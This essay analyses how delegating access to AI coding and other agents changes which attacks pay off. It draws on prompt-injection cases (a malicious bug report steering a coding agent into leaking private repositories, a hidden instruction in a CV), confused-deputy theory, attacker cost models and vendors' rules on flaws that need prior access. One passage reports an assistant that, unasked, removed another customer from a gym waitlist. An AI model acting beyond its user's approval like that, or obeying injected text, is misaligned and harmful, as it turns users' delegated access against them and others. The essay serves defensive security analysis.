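# How delegating to AI agents changes which attacks are worth attempting

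## What people hand over to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision. The model itself only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose what to do next. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools, and adds that organisations can deploy the result with little or no human oversight. A coding agent reads and edits a software project and runs commands on a computer. Other agents answer email, browse the web or book appointments.

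Delegated access means the files, commands, accounts and network connections that a user lets an AI agent use on their behalf. Users grant this access because an agent cannot, for example, repair a project it cannot open. Someone who can influence the agent may then be able to use the same access without first breaking into the user's computer.

### From bug report to finished fix

Suppose a developer maintains a small program that other people download. The source code is on a public hosting site, where anyone with an account can report a problem. A stranger reports that the program crashes when it opens an empty file. The developer starts a coding agent in the project's folder and tells it in one sentence to fix the bug.

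*How Claude Code works*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, divides a job like this into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent cycles through these phases, using what it learns from one step to decide the next. A single job can involve dozens of actions.

To fix the crash, the agent first reads the report, including anything the stranger pasted into it. It searches the project for the code that opens files and reads the likely candidates. It may look up the documentation of a library, a ready-made component that the project depends on. It also loads any notes it saved during earlier sessions and, if the project has one, a file of standing instructions. Then it runs the program to reproduce the crash, edits the code and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. Once the tests pass, the developer can have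 it record the change in the project's history and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main version.

The developer is supposed to review that proposal. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) uses almost the same job as a running example and points out how much the review has to cover: whether the patch removes the flaw, whether it disturbs security-sensitive behaviour elsewhere, and whether the agent's new tests check anything beyond the agent's own work. The review also happens only after the agent has run its commands.

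The developer wrote only one sentence of the text that went into this job. A stranger wrote the bug report, the library's maintainers wrote the documentation, and the error messages came from programs written by other people. This is usually harmless, and developers worked the same way before agents existed. But a developer reads a bug report and then decides what to type, whereas an agent can act on what it reads directly.

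### Whose permissions the agent uses

An operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the user who started it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop therefore starts with the developer's permissions. Anthropic's list of what the agent can access includes "Any command you could run".

Credentials extend that reach well past the laptop. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system, and a developer's machine tends to hold several, such as one for the code hosting site, one for a cloud provider and perhaps one for publishing new versions of the program. The agent can use a credential without knowing the password. If the developer has already signed in to the hosting site from the command line, commands the agent sends there go out under the developer's name. Gumbley and Ryan note in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that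 developers need elevated privileges to do their jobs. A compromised assistant could use those privileges to move from the laptop to the live systems that customers depend on.

Products limit this reach in different ways. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent needs the developer's approval before it edits files or runs most commands, and before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder. Anthropic explains in its security documentation that the folder boundary is only a permission prompt. A command that the developer approves can still write anywhere the developer's account can. Interactive terminal sessions now start in an automatic mode instead, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. A developer who wants a firmer limit can turn on a sandbox, which restricts what a program can read, change or contact.

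Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces this sandbox, which blocks network access and lets commands write only inside the project. The agent must request approval to go further, though users can widen the sandbox or remove it altogether. Some agents can thus do whatever their users can do from the start, while others can do so only if the user allows it.

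Practical needs push people to give agents more freedom. An agent with no network connection cannot install a missing component, and one that asks permission for everything needs someone constantly available to respond. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI argues that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorisation, and proposes automatic review by another agent instead.

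In May 2026, however, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, joined international partners in telling organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. An organisation can follow the first part of this advice without following the second. Fixing a crash on an empty file is a low-risk task, but the agent doing it has access to whatever the developer's account can reach, however small the bug.

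### Why a stranger's text can redirect the agent

Prompt injection is placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. It was named after an older attack on websites, but the comparison is useful mostly for showing how the two attacks differ.

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it with commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site inserts whatever a visitor types directly into such a command, so a visitor can type text that the database will run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

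Language models have no separate channel for instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The developer's request, the bug report and the source code all arrive in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

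Companies that build agents label each stretch of text with its source and train models to give the user's words priority over words from a web page. This helps, but the labels do not constrain the model the way a separate channel constrains a database. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a model's internal representation of a text's source depends more on how the text sounds than on its label. They tested models from 2025, so the effect may be weaker in current ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

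The bug report is in one respect a harder case than the CV. While a CV shouldn't contain instructions for the agent, an honest bug report lists the steps that make the program crash, and the agent should follow them. A rule against obeying anything in a bug report would make the agent useless for this job. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the developer's request, and an attacker can write the report to influence that judgement. This fits the observation in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing something.

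Dykstra distinguishes more sharply between people and agents. Manipulating a colleague takes social engineering, which organisations recognise as an attack and train against, while anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can try to steer it. OpenAI's observation suggests that the methods are converging, but Dykstra's point about effort still holds, since filing a bug report takes less effort than winning an employee's confidence. Software Mansion, a software company, lists a case from May 2025 that closely resembles the running example, in which a malicious report in a public project led an agent to fetch data from private projects and expose it in a pull request.

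Any particular attempt may still fail. Models refuse many injected instructions, and better training can raise the share they refuse, but nothing guarantees that they will refuse them all. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that the problem "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission is more persuasive because a company that sells agents has little commercial reason to volunteer it.

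### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the "confused deputy," decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record statistics on its own use, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory where the statistics were stored. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write there,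 and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to keep the two separate. A confused deputy, then, is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to act for them.

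Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the compiler's debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Agents go wrong in the same way when they are given more access. A model that can only summarise bug reports is a poor target, because an attacker who misleads it gets only a bad summary. If the same model is connected to a command line and a signed-in account, an attacker who misleads it can use the developer's access.

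*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the modern version of the problem in one line: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Conventional access checks handle this poorly because they test only whether an account has permission, and the agent's account does. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to a division of roles in which one party requests the task, another chooses the action, a third holds the credentials and a fourth receives the request. They also observe that a resource the agent has permission to open, such as an email inbox, can be a place where strangers can put text.

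Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem was the capability, a reference to a file that carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records couldn't provide one for them. This works because the compiler receives the customer's choice of file in one known place. The problem is harder to repair in an AI agent because a stranger's instructions arrive mixed into the material the agent needs for its job. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call.

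### Who steers the agent, and whose access it uses

News about AI and hacking tends to run together three situations that need different responses.

Some attackers use AI systems of their own. The Australian Signals Directorate reported in 2026 that malicious actors increasingly build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. The victims of these attacks may never have used an AI agent.

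An agent can also cause harm when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate commented on an ABC News story about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

In the remaining situation, which the bug report illustrates, an outsider exploits access that the victim delegated. NIST calls this agent hijacking and describes an attacker who inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing it to act harmfully. NIST's 2026 request for information makes much the same distinctions. It lists hostile data separately from uncompromised models that misbehave, and it excludes using agents to carry out cyberattacks.

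Real incidents can mix these categories. For example, an attacker might well use an AI system to write the bug report that hijacks somebody else's agent. A hijacking may also look like an agent's own mistake afterwards, since both leave a trail of actions under the user's name. The difference is that in a hijacking, an outsider steered the agent. Hijacking also differs from ordinary AI-assisted hacking because the access came from the victim.

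Many known attack techniques are useful only to someone who already has access to the victim's machine or account, so an attacker had to weigh the effort of getting that access against what the technique would gain. The developer with the crashing program has already given such access to an agent that reads bug reports from strangers. The subject here is hijacked delegation, and the question is which attacks become worth attempting once the victim has granted the access.

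## How attackers decide what is worth attempting

Most people who use the internet are careless about security, but most of them come to no harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why. They cited a survey in which 90% of people shared passwords across accounts and 14% had never changed their banking password. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in any year. The damage would be far worse if attackers exploited every weakness they could.

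Their explanation is that most possible attacks lose money. A trick that opens one person's account may cost more than it brings in when tried on a million people, in which case a criminal who works for profit gives up on it. They wrote this long before anyone had an AI agent, but the same accounting can show what changes when victims delegate access.

### The dog's name

There are far too few attackers for each of two billion ordinary users to face one of their own. In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley supposed that there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, and users still outnumbered them a thousand to one. Security engineers often picture one attacker trying everything against one defender, who is then only as safe as the weakest point. That picture may suit a bank, but it can't describe two billion users.

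Attackers therefore target many people at once, which makes researching each person expensive. Suppose somebody uses their dog's name as a bank password. Anyone who knows the dog might get into the account. A stranger doesn't know which people chose such a password or what their dogs are called, and would have to research a million dogs to find out. Florêncio and Herley argue that this research costs far more than it is worth. The result is "bankruptcy in expectation", meaning that the attacker loses money on average once failures are counted.

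An attacker can estimate the profit from an attack by multiplying each user's chance of falling for it by the gain from that user, then adding up the results. The attacker then discounts the total by the chance that a bank or other service catches the fraud, and subtracts the cost of reaching everyone. Careful users add almost nothing to the total but still cost money to reach, so they unknowingly protect careless ones. A bad habit is also safer when few people share it, because the attacker must still pay to reach everyone who doesn't.

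A dog's name is still a poor password. It is safe only while finding the names of a million people's dogs takes a lot of work. If that became easy, the same passwords would be dangerous.

### Mass attacks and handmade ones

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly rises. A non-scalable attack takes more work for each additional person, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

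Herley compared the two using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. He assumed that the campaign broke even, so it also cost about $2,800. For the same amount, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage labour on each victim could target 386 people, while the spammer reached about 900,000 times as many.

Working harder on each victim does not close a gap that size. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, and 72% fell for personalised ones. That 4.5-fold improvement hardly helps an attacker who reaches hundreds of thousands of times fewer people. The spammer could not afford to personalise either. Each message earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so a 4.5-fold better response would justify spending only a few thousandths of a cent more on each.

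A handmade attack can still pay if its victims are worth much more than average. In one of Herley's examples, the targeted attacker reaches 10,000 times fewer people than a mass attacker but gains 1,000 times as much from each success, so it needs a success rate more than ten times higher to gain more overall. The attacker must also be able to tell from outside which victims are valuable, and most people don't stand out. Herley concludes that attacks requiring individual effort, however clever, reach only a tiny fraction of users.

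That conclusion depends on how much individual effort an attack takes, which in 2010 meant a person's working hours. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, suggest that Herley's conclusion against personalisation "might no longer hold true in times of artificial intelligence". They mention this in passing in a paper about electronic voting and did not test it. Still, the hour of labour per victim is the right figure to doubt, because it is why the targeted attacker did worse in Herley's comparison.

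### The attacker's calculation

Expected profit is the average gain from an attack, counting failures, minus its costs. It depends on five quantities:

- N, the number of targets the attacker tries
- p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds
- G, the gain from a success
- c, the per-target cost, which the attacker pays for each additional target whether or not the attempt works
- F, the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, however many targets there are

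The formula is:

**Expected profit = N(pG − c) − F**

Florêncio and Herley's calculation reduces to this if all targets are alike and reaching N of them costs F + cN. Here p includes their allowance for banks that catch the fraud.

Each attempt brings in pG on average and costs c, so a campaign can be profitable only if pG exceeds c. If pG is less than c, every extra target adds to the loss. When pG does exceed c, each target earns an average margin of pG − c, and the number of targets N must exceed F/(pG − c) for those margins to more than cover the fixed cost F.

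Some techniques need prior privileges, meaning existing access to the victim's machine or account. For these, c includes the cost of getting that access. The following example uses invented numbers to compare an attacker who has to pay for access with one whose victim has already given it to an agent.

| | Attacker pays for access | Victim's agent already has access |
|---|---|---|
| Per-target cost (c) | $50 | $0.01 |
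| Chance of success (p) | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Gain from a success (G) | $100 | $100 |
| Average takings per target (pG) | $10 | $0.20 |
| Margin per target (pG − c) | −$40 | $0.19 |

The attacker who pays for access loses $40 on every target, before any fixed costs. With the cheap access, the attacker makes an average of $0.19 per target before fixed costs. If the fixed cost is $1,000 and the attacker tries 10,000 targets, the margins add up to $1,900 and the profit is $900. The attacker breaks even at about 5,264 targets, which is $1,000 divided by $0.19.

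The attack became profitable even though its success rate fell fiftyfold, because the cost of an attempt fell 5,000-fold. On average, 9,980 of the 10,000 attempts fail, but those failures cost the attacker less than $100 in total, and the 20 successes bring in $2,000. The lowest success rate that covers the per-target cost is c/G. This rate is one in two when an attempt costs $50, and one in 10,000 when it costs one cent. The attacker needs additional successes to recover the fixed cost.

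A low success rate is therefore weak reassurance by itself. If a defender halves the rate from 0.002 to 0.001, the attacker's $900 profit at 10,000 targets becomes a $100 loss. But the attacker can still break even by trying about 11,100 targets, if that many are within reach.

Per-target costs this low do occur, at least in research. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines attacks on AI trading agents through the news and posts they read. It puts the cost of each extra victim at $0, since one planted item reaches every agent on the same feed. Its estimates of the attacker's profit are less reliable because they depend on a theoretical estimate of how trades move prices. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more generally that attackers who automate will tolerate low success rates because they care about total profit across many varied victims.

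### When good targets are rare

In the low-cost version of the example, the attacker tries everyone. An attacker with higher costs has to choose targets, and in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) worked out how badly choosing targets can turn out for the attacker.

He calls a target viable if attacking it yields a profit. Attacking everyone pays only if the viable fraction of the population, d, exceeds C/(G + C). C is the cost of an attack and G is the gain net of that cost, so this is the same condition as pG > c in different notation. If 1% of people are viable, each success must net more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

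When that condition fails, the attacker has to guess who is viable from outward signs such as a person's address or job. Herley models an attacker who guesses rather well, ranking a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If a success gains nine times what a failure costs and one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy finds about 82% of the viable people. If one in a hundred is viable, it finds only 34% of them, so making viable people ten times rarer cuts the number of victims 24-fold. When viable people are very rare, making them ten times rarer still can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. The viable people who aren't attacked would have been profitable to rob, but the attacker can't distinguish them from the people who wouldn't.

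Attackers can't easily learn to recognize viable victims through practice, because when such victims are rare, there are few examples to learn from. An attacker can also run out of money before finding one. Herley considers someone with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries. This attacker has roughly a 60% chance of going broke before the first success, even if the attack would be very profitable in the long run.

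Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that scammers save time by telling an implausible story. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A ridiculous story about a Nigerian fortune puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends that time on people who might pay.

Variety among victims makes the search even harder. Herley splits one pool of vulnerable people into 20 smaller pools, each requiring its own attack. The attacker's best strategy then catches about one-seventeenth as many people, although just as many are vulnerable. People lose some of this protection when they all use the same few agents.

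Much of Herley's argument about choosing victims no longer applies when attempts are cheap. He notes that if an attempt costs nothing, the attacker profits as long as some viable victims exist, and so has little reason to hold back. At one cent a target, the attacker in the example never needs to find out which of the 10,000 were worth attacking. Delegated access can therefore save an attacker both the cost of getting in and the work of choosing targets.

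In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley warns against rounding an attack's costs down to zero. If any attack were truly free, he points out, criminals would use it on everybody continuously, and spam would drown out all other traffic. The Nigerian scam is nearly free until somebody replies, when the scammer has to start spending time on the conversation.

### Access is not yet money

The example also assumes that a success is worth $100, which may be its most generous number. Herley explains that criminals who steal bank passwords have trouble turning them into cash because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud. Thieves get around this with "money mules", who receive a stolen transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits how much the thieves can cash out, however many passwords they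 have.

Control of a computer was worth even less. Herley cites a market that paid about $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines, or at most 18 cents each. With a gain of 18 cents instead of $100, the cheap attack brings in less than four hundredths of a cent per target but costs one cent, so it loses money again even though access is as cheap as before.

A coding agent signed in to a developer's accounts is probably worth more than 18 cents to an attacker. How much more depends on what valuable things the attacker can find in those accounts and anything else the agent can reach, and the attacker has to pay for that search or automate it.

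What attackers stand to gain also changes over time. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, only briefly, observing that it works best on people with poor backups. By 2025 average payouts exceeded $2 million, according to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), with gangs favouring high-profile targets. One reason is Bitcoin, which *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) credits with changing the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. The low prices Herley cited for stolen access reflect the criminal markets of his day and may no longer hold.

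### Fixed costs and obscure software

A criminal may first need an exploit, which is a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw in software. An exploit costs much more to develop than to reuse. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines how this affects mass attackers. In the model, an exploit earns less over time as people update their software, and the attacker pays for a new one only when the old one no longer brings in enough.

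The researchers compared the model's predictions with two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. The data supported the predictions that mass attackers tend to stick with one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and are slow to take up new ones. Earlier research had found that attacks on the web used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws. Security software can't record attacks it doesn't detect, so quiet, targeted break-ins are probably underrepresented in such data. But for mass attacks, the data are good evidence that fixed costs hold criminals back. Thousands of known flaws went unused because the exploits that attackers already had were good enough.

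Carlini and colleagues use a toy model in which fixed costs are also central. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per exploit, times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. The number of people affected includes only victims on whom the attack works, so it corresponds to Np in the formula above. The model has no separate term for the cost of each attempt, which matters little when one exploit compromises millions of machines. For hijacked agents, it helps to keep c separate because the cost of getting in is the part that delegation changes.

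The toy model explains why attackers concentrate on popular programs and ignore obscure ones. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. Attackers also use the same crude attack on every victim, such as locking all their files, because working out what each person would pay most to protect takes too long. Criminals who do study their victims closely have usually been able to target only a few.

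Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can remove this choice. A model can look for easy flaws in programs that no human attacker would bother with, and it can read through each victim's files for whatever is worth most. They even suggest that models could gather personal details from social media to help guess passwords, which would make the dog's name cheap to look up. The models' mistakes matter less than one might expect. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. (This assumes that the failures don't alert anyone.)

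After testing several such attacks, they concluded in May 2025 that all of them were probably still too expensive to be profitable "for now". They did not expect this to last, since the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. That August, *Ransomware 3.0* described a prototype that cost about $0.70 per run in commercial model fees, and argued that such prices make it worth attacking smaller victims "once deemed unprofitable". But the $0.70 covers the model's work, and an attacker still has to break into the victim's systems and collect the money.

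Both papers are about attackers who bring their own AI. Carlini and colleagues' blackmail scenario starts with an attacker who can already run programs on the victim's computer, so it tells us little about how hard it is to gain that access. Hijacking an agent to which the victim has delegated work can make it easier. An attacker might benefit from both changes, using the victim's agent to gain access and cheap models to do the work.

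### What the formula leaves out

Some attackers don't want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude people driven by curiosity, revenge or fame, as well as "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. A government that wants one dissident's messages doesn't care about the average return on 10,000 strangers. Carlini and colleagues mention the hackers who changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice" in 1996 and earned nothing from it. Cheap access helps these attackers too, but the profit formula cannot predict what they will do with it.

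The formula also uses averages, so it leaves out any link between how much a target is worth and how careful they are. Suppose, in the cheap version of the example, that half the targets are worth $20 each and half are worth $180, so the average gain is still $100. Suppose the $180 targets are so careful that attacks on them never work, and attacks on the $20 targets succeed at a rate of 0.004. The average success rate is still 0.002, but the attacker takes in an average of four cents per target and loses $700 on the campaign. If attacks instead work only on the $180 targets, at the same rate of 0.004, the attacker makes a profit of $2,500. Whether people with valuable access are more careful with their agents than other people could therefore matter more than the average success rate.

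Competition among criminals lowers G. Several attackers may reach the same victim and have to share the proceeds, and Herley argued in a 2010 paper that mass attacks turn stolen goods into cheap commodities. If rivals drove the gain in the example down from $100 to $50, the attacker would lose $100 instead of making $900. The first criminals to use a new method may therefore profit while their imitators lose money. Even a profitable attack may not be attempted, since Florêncio and Herley expect each attacker to choose whichever attack pays best. Someone who can earn more from ordinary phishing has no reason to use agents to make $900.

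Finally, the formula leaves out punishment. A 1% chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid is equivalent to a $1,000 cost, which more than cancels the $900. An attacker who never expects to face a court can ignore this risk. For other attackers, it probably grows with the size of the campaign because, as Herley points out, an attack that reaches millions of people is hard to hide.

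## Why attacks that needed prior access were set aside

People who find a flaw in a program usually report it to the company that makes the program, which decides whether and when to fix it. Companies have long turned away reports of techniques that need prior privileges, for two good reasons. Getting into the victim's machine or account was hard, and an attacker who was already in could often do the same damage more easily some other way. Only the first reason depends on how hard it is to get access, so delegating access to an AI agent doesn't affect the two equally, though people tend to treat them as one.

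### The airtight hatchway

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, made the classic case for turning such reports away in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006), a title he has reused for many posts since. *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (jpluimers, 2025) points out that the title comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Two characters are stuck in a spaceship's airlock, about to go out into space, and one of them has thought of an escape plan that only works from the other side of the door.

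Chen imagined a serious bug in which typing a very long file name makes a program run code of the typist's choosing. The typist could already run any code they liked by putting it in a program and starting it. Chen listed seven steps for exploiting the bug and two for running the program. Calling the bug a security hole would be like calling a house insecure because a burglar could unlock the windows from the inside. A bug becomes a security hole, he argued, only when it lets someone do something they normally couldn't.

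The first line of some reports shows that the attacker already has access. Chen (2010) collected openings from real reports to Microsoft, including "On a compromised machine, you can…". Chen (2023) described a report about a Windows component that could run commands. Microsoft asked the finder what an attacker could do with it that they couldn't do otherwise, and the finder answered, "I don't know. I am not a professional attacker." Another report soon followed about a script that deleted all the files of anyone who ran it, but the script could delete only files that person already had permission to delete.

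The reports kept coming. In July 2026, Chen wrote about one in which an attacker could switch off security features by changing settings that only an administrator can change. He then realised he had already published a post about the same kind of report.

The case closest to delegation is one in which the user gives the attacker access. Chen (2022) discussed a developer tool that could run commands from a file. Before using the file, the tool warned that clicking "OK" might allow arbitrary code to run. People clicked "OK" and then reported that they had found a way to make the tool run arbitrary code. Chen was unsympathetic to these reports because an attacker who could get a user to accept that warning wouldn't need a subtle bug.

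### Two reasons for saying no

Suppose someone downloads a malicious photo-sorting program. It has the user's permissions, so it can open the user's tax return and copy it. Suppose the program could also trick the word processor into revealing the tax return. However ingenious that trick is, its marginal gain is zero, because it adds nothing to what the attacker could already do.

The other reason for turning a report away is that the technique, though useful, requires the attacker to get in first. Microsoft uses this reasoning in its *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which sets out the flaws it intends to fix with security updates. Some Windows features make attacks harder without fully preventing them. Microsoft explains that bypassing one poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also break through a stronger barrier or use something like social engineering.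 The bypass may still be quite valuable to an attacker who has done that.

The invented figures from the attacker's calculation show why the difference matters. At $50 an attempt and one success in ten, each successful entry cost $500 on average, compared with $5 using an agent that already had the access. Suppose the user's files are worth $100 and a protected password store on the same machine is worth another $40.

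| What the attacker does once inside | Gain | Cost of the technique | Profit if entry costs $500 | Profit if entry costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the files directly | $100 | $0 | −$400 | $95 |
| Gets the same files by a clever trick | $100 | $5 | −$405 | $90 |
| Copies the files and opens the protected store | $140 | $5 | −$365 | $130 |

The clever trick wastes $5 of the attacker's money whatever entry costs, so a company can keep ignoring it even when access becomes cheap. Opening the protected store is worth an extra $35 to an attacker who is already inside, but one who works for profit won't spend $500 to get in. If entry costs only $5, the company has reason to reconsider that technique.

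The marginal-gain argument also assumes that an attacker who has gained any access has complete control. Chen reasoned in 2006 that if an attack requires changing a setting, the attacker must already be able to run code and could simply run something worse. This is right when the attacker's own program changes the setting. But if an AI agent changes it after reading a stranger's text, the stranger may have obtained only that one action, because the agent might refuse a more obviously harmful request. A technique that turned one small action into full control would be very useful to this stranger, though an attacker whose program was already running wouldn't need it.

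### How companies wrote the rule down

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser, excludes "physically-local" attacks from its threat model, the set of attacks its developers try to stop. The *Chrome Security FAQ* says there is "no way for Chrome (or any application) to defend" against someone who has logged in as the user or can run software with the user's privileges. Such an attacker can read the user's data or alter the browser itself. The FAQ excludes infected machines for the same reason. The attacker may be far away, but the malicious code can do anything the user can do.

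This is the marginal-gain argument from the defender's side. An attacker with ten ways to read a file doesn't much mind losing one.

Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for a Windows flaw if it violates the purpose of a security boundary or feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, Microsoft will by default only consider a change for a future version, though it allows for exceptions. A security boundary separates parts of a system that have different levels of trust, such as two users' accounts. Microsoft lists ten boundaries, along with some things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. In January 2019, four months after first publishing the criteria, it added to the second list the line between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator can already turn off security features, so breaking into the kernel from an administrator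 account doesn't count as crossing a security boundary.

In a 2010 post, Chen applied the same reasoning to a kernel component flaw that only administrators could trigger. He wrote that Microsoft should fix it, but as an ordinary bug.

The rule also affects researchers' pay. Many companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft's Edge browser team began its series *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* with local attacks, which people often report but the company doesn't reward. Researchers who live on bounties have little reason to look for such techniques, so the public record may understate how many exist by an unknown amount.

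### What a severity score leaves out

An organisation with thousands of known software flaws has to fix some before others, and it often starts by looking at their severity scores. The standard scoring system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST (2023), the non-profit that manages it, explains that the score assumes the worst about current threats and the user's environment unless someone supplies those details.

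Two of the inputs, Attack Vector and Privileges Required, concern access. Attack Vector describes where the attack has to come from. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, lists its values as Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical. A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit directly is Network, while one that requires something to happen on the victim's machine is usually Local. Privileges Required can be None, Low or High, where High means significant control, such as an administrator has. Other things being equal, a flaw scores lower if it is Local or needs more privileges.

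CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* defines Privileges Required as the privileges an attacker must hold before exploiting a flaw. How the attacker gets them is "outside the scope of this metric", so a flaw that requires an ordinary user's access gets the same value whether that access costs $500 or $5. However, accounts that people can create for themselves generally don't count as required privileges if the attacker can obtain them as part of the attack.

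Scoring details can change a flaw's severity rating. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, examines a flaw that requires a malicious file on the victim's Windows machine. The flaw scores 7.3 (high) under version 3.1 of CVSS and 5.4 (medium) under version 4.0, which has a separate input for conditions that must hold before an attack can work.

### Local flaws that always counted

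Companies still cared about flaws that started on the victim's machine if they took an attacker across a security boundary. In 2006, Chen warned that the harmless-looking bug in his example would be a fatal security hole in a program with higher privileges than the person typing. Chromium's developers generally exclude local attacks, but they may treat a flaw as a security bug if somebody can use Chrome to gain higher privileges on the machine.

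Before Windows Vista, Windows had a well-known problem of this kind. Members of its Power Users group officially had fewer rights than administrators. In *The Case of the Insecure Security Software*, which Microsoft hosts, Mark Russinovich recalls wanting to know why most people considered the two groups equivalent. He wrote a tool to check permissions and found files, settings and other companies' services that a Power User, or an attacker with a Power User's account, could modify to become an administrator.

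Intruders in company networks often depend on such steps. Suppose an intruder has tricked an employee into giving up control of a laptop and now wants an administrator's account. The intruder has already spent the $500, so the next technique is worth trying if it will gain more than it costs. In the table, opening the protected store is worth $35 to this intruder even in the column where the whole attack loses money. The old rule was therefore a better guide to mass attacks than to determined intruders. Phones and cloud computing later brought local flaws into the first group too, by making it normal to run strangers' programs alongside valuable data.

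### Google defends the infected machine

In July 2024, Google began defending against the kind of attacker that Chromium's developers had excluded. It was concerned about infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and cookies from infected computers and send them to criminals. A cookie is data that a website stores in the browser, often to keep the user signed in. A thief who copies a sign-in cookie may get into the account without the password.

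Windows already encrypted Chrome's cookies in a way that protected them from other users of the computer, but not from a malicious program running as the user (Google, 2024). Chrome 127 introduced App-Bound Encryption, which ties the encrypted data to Chrome. A Windows service with higher privileges checks which application is requesting the data and refuses any application other than Chrome. Malware must now either gain those privileges or interfere with Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to detect either.

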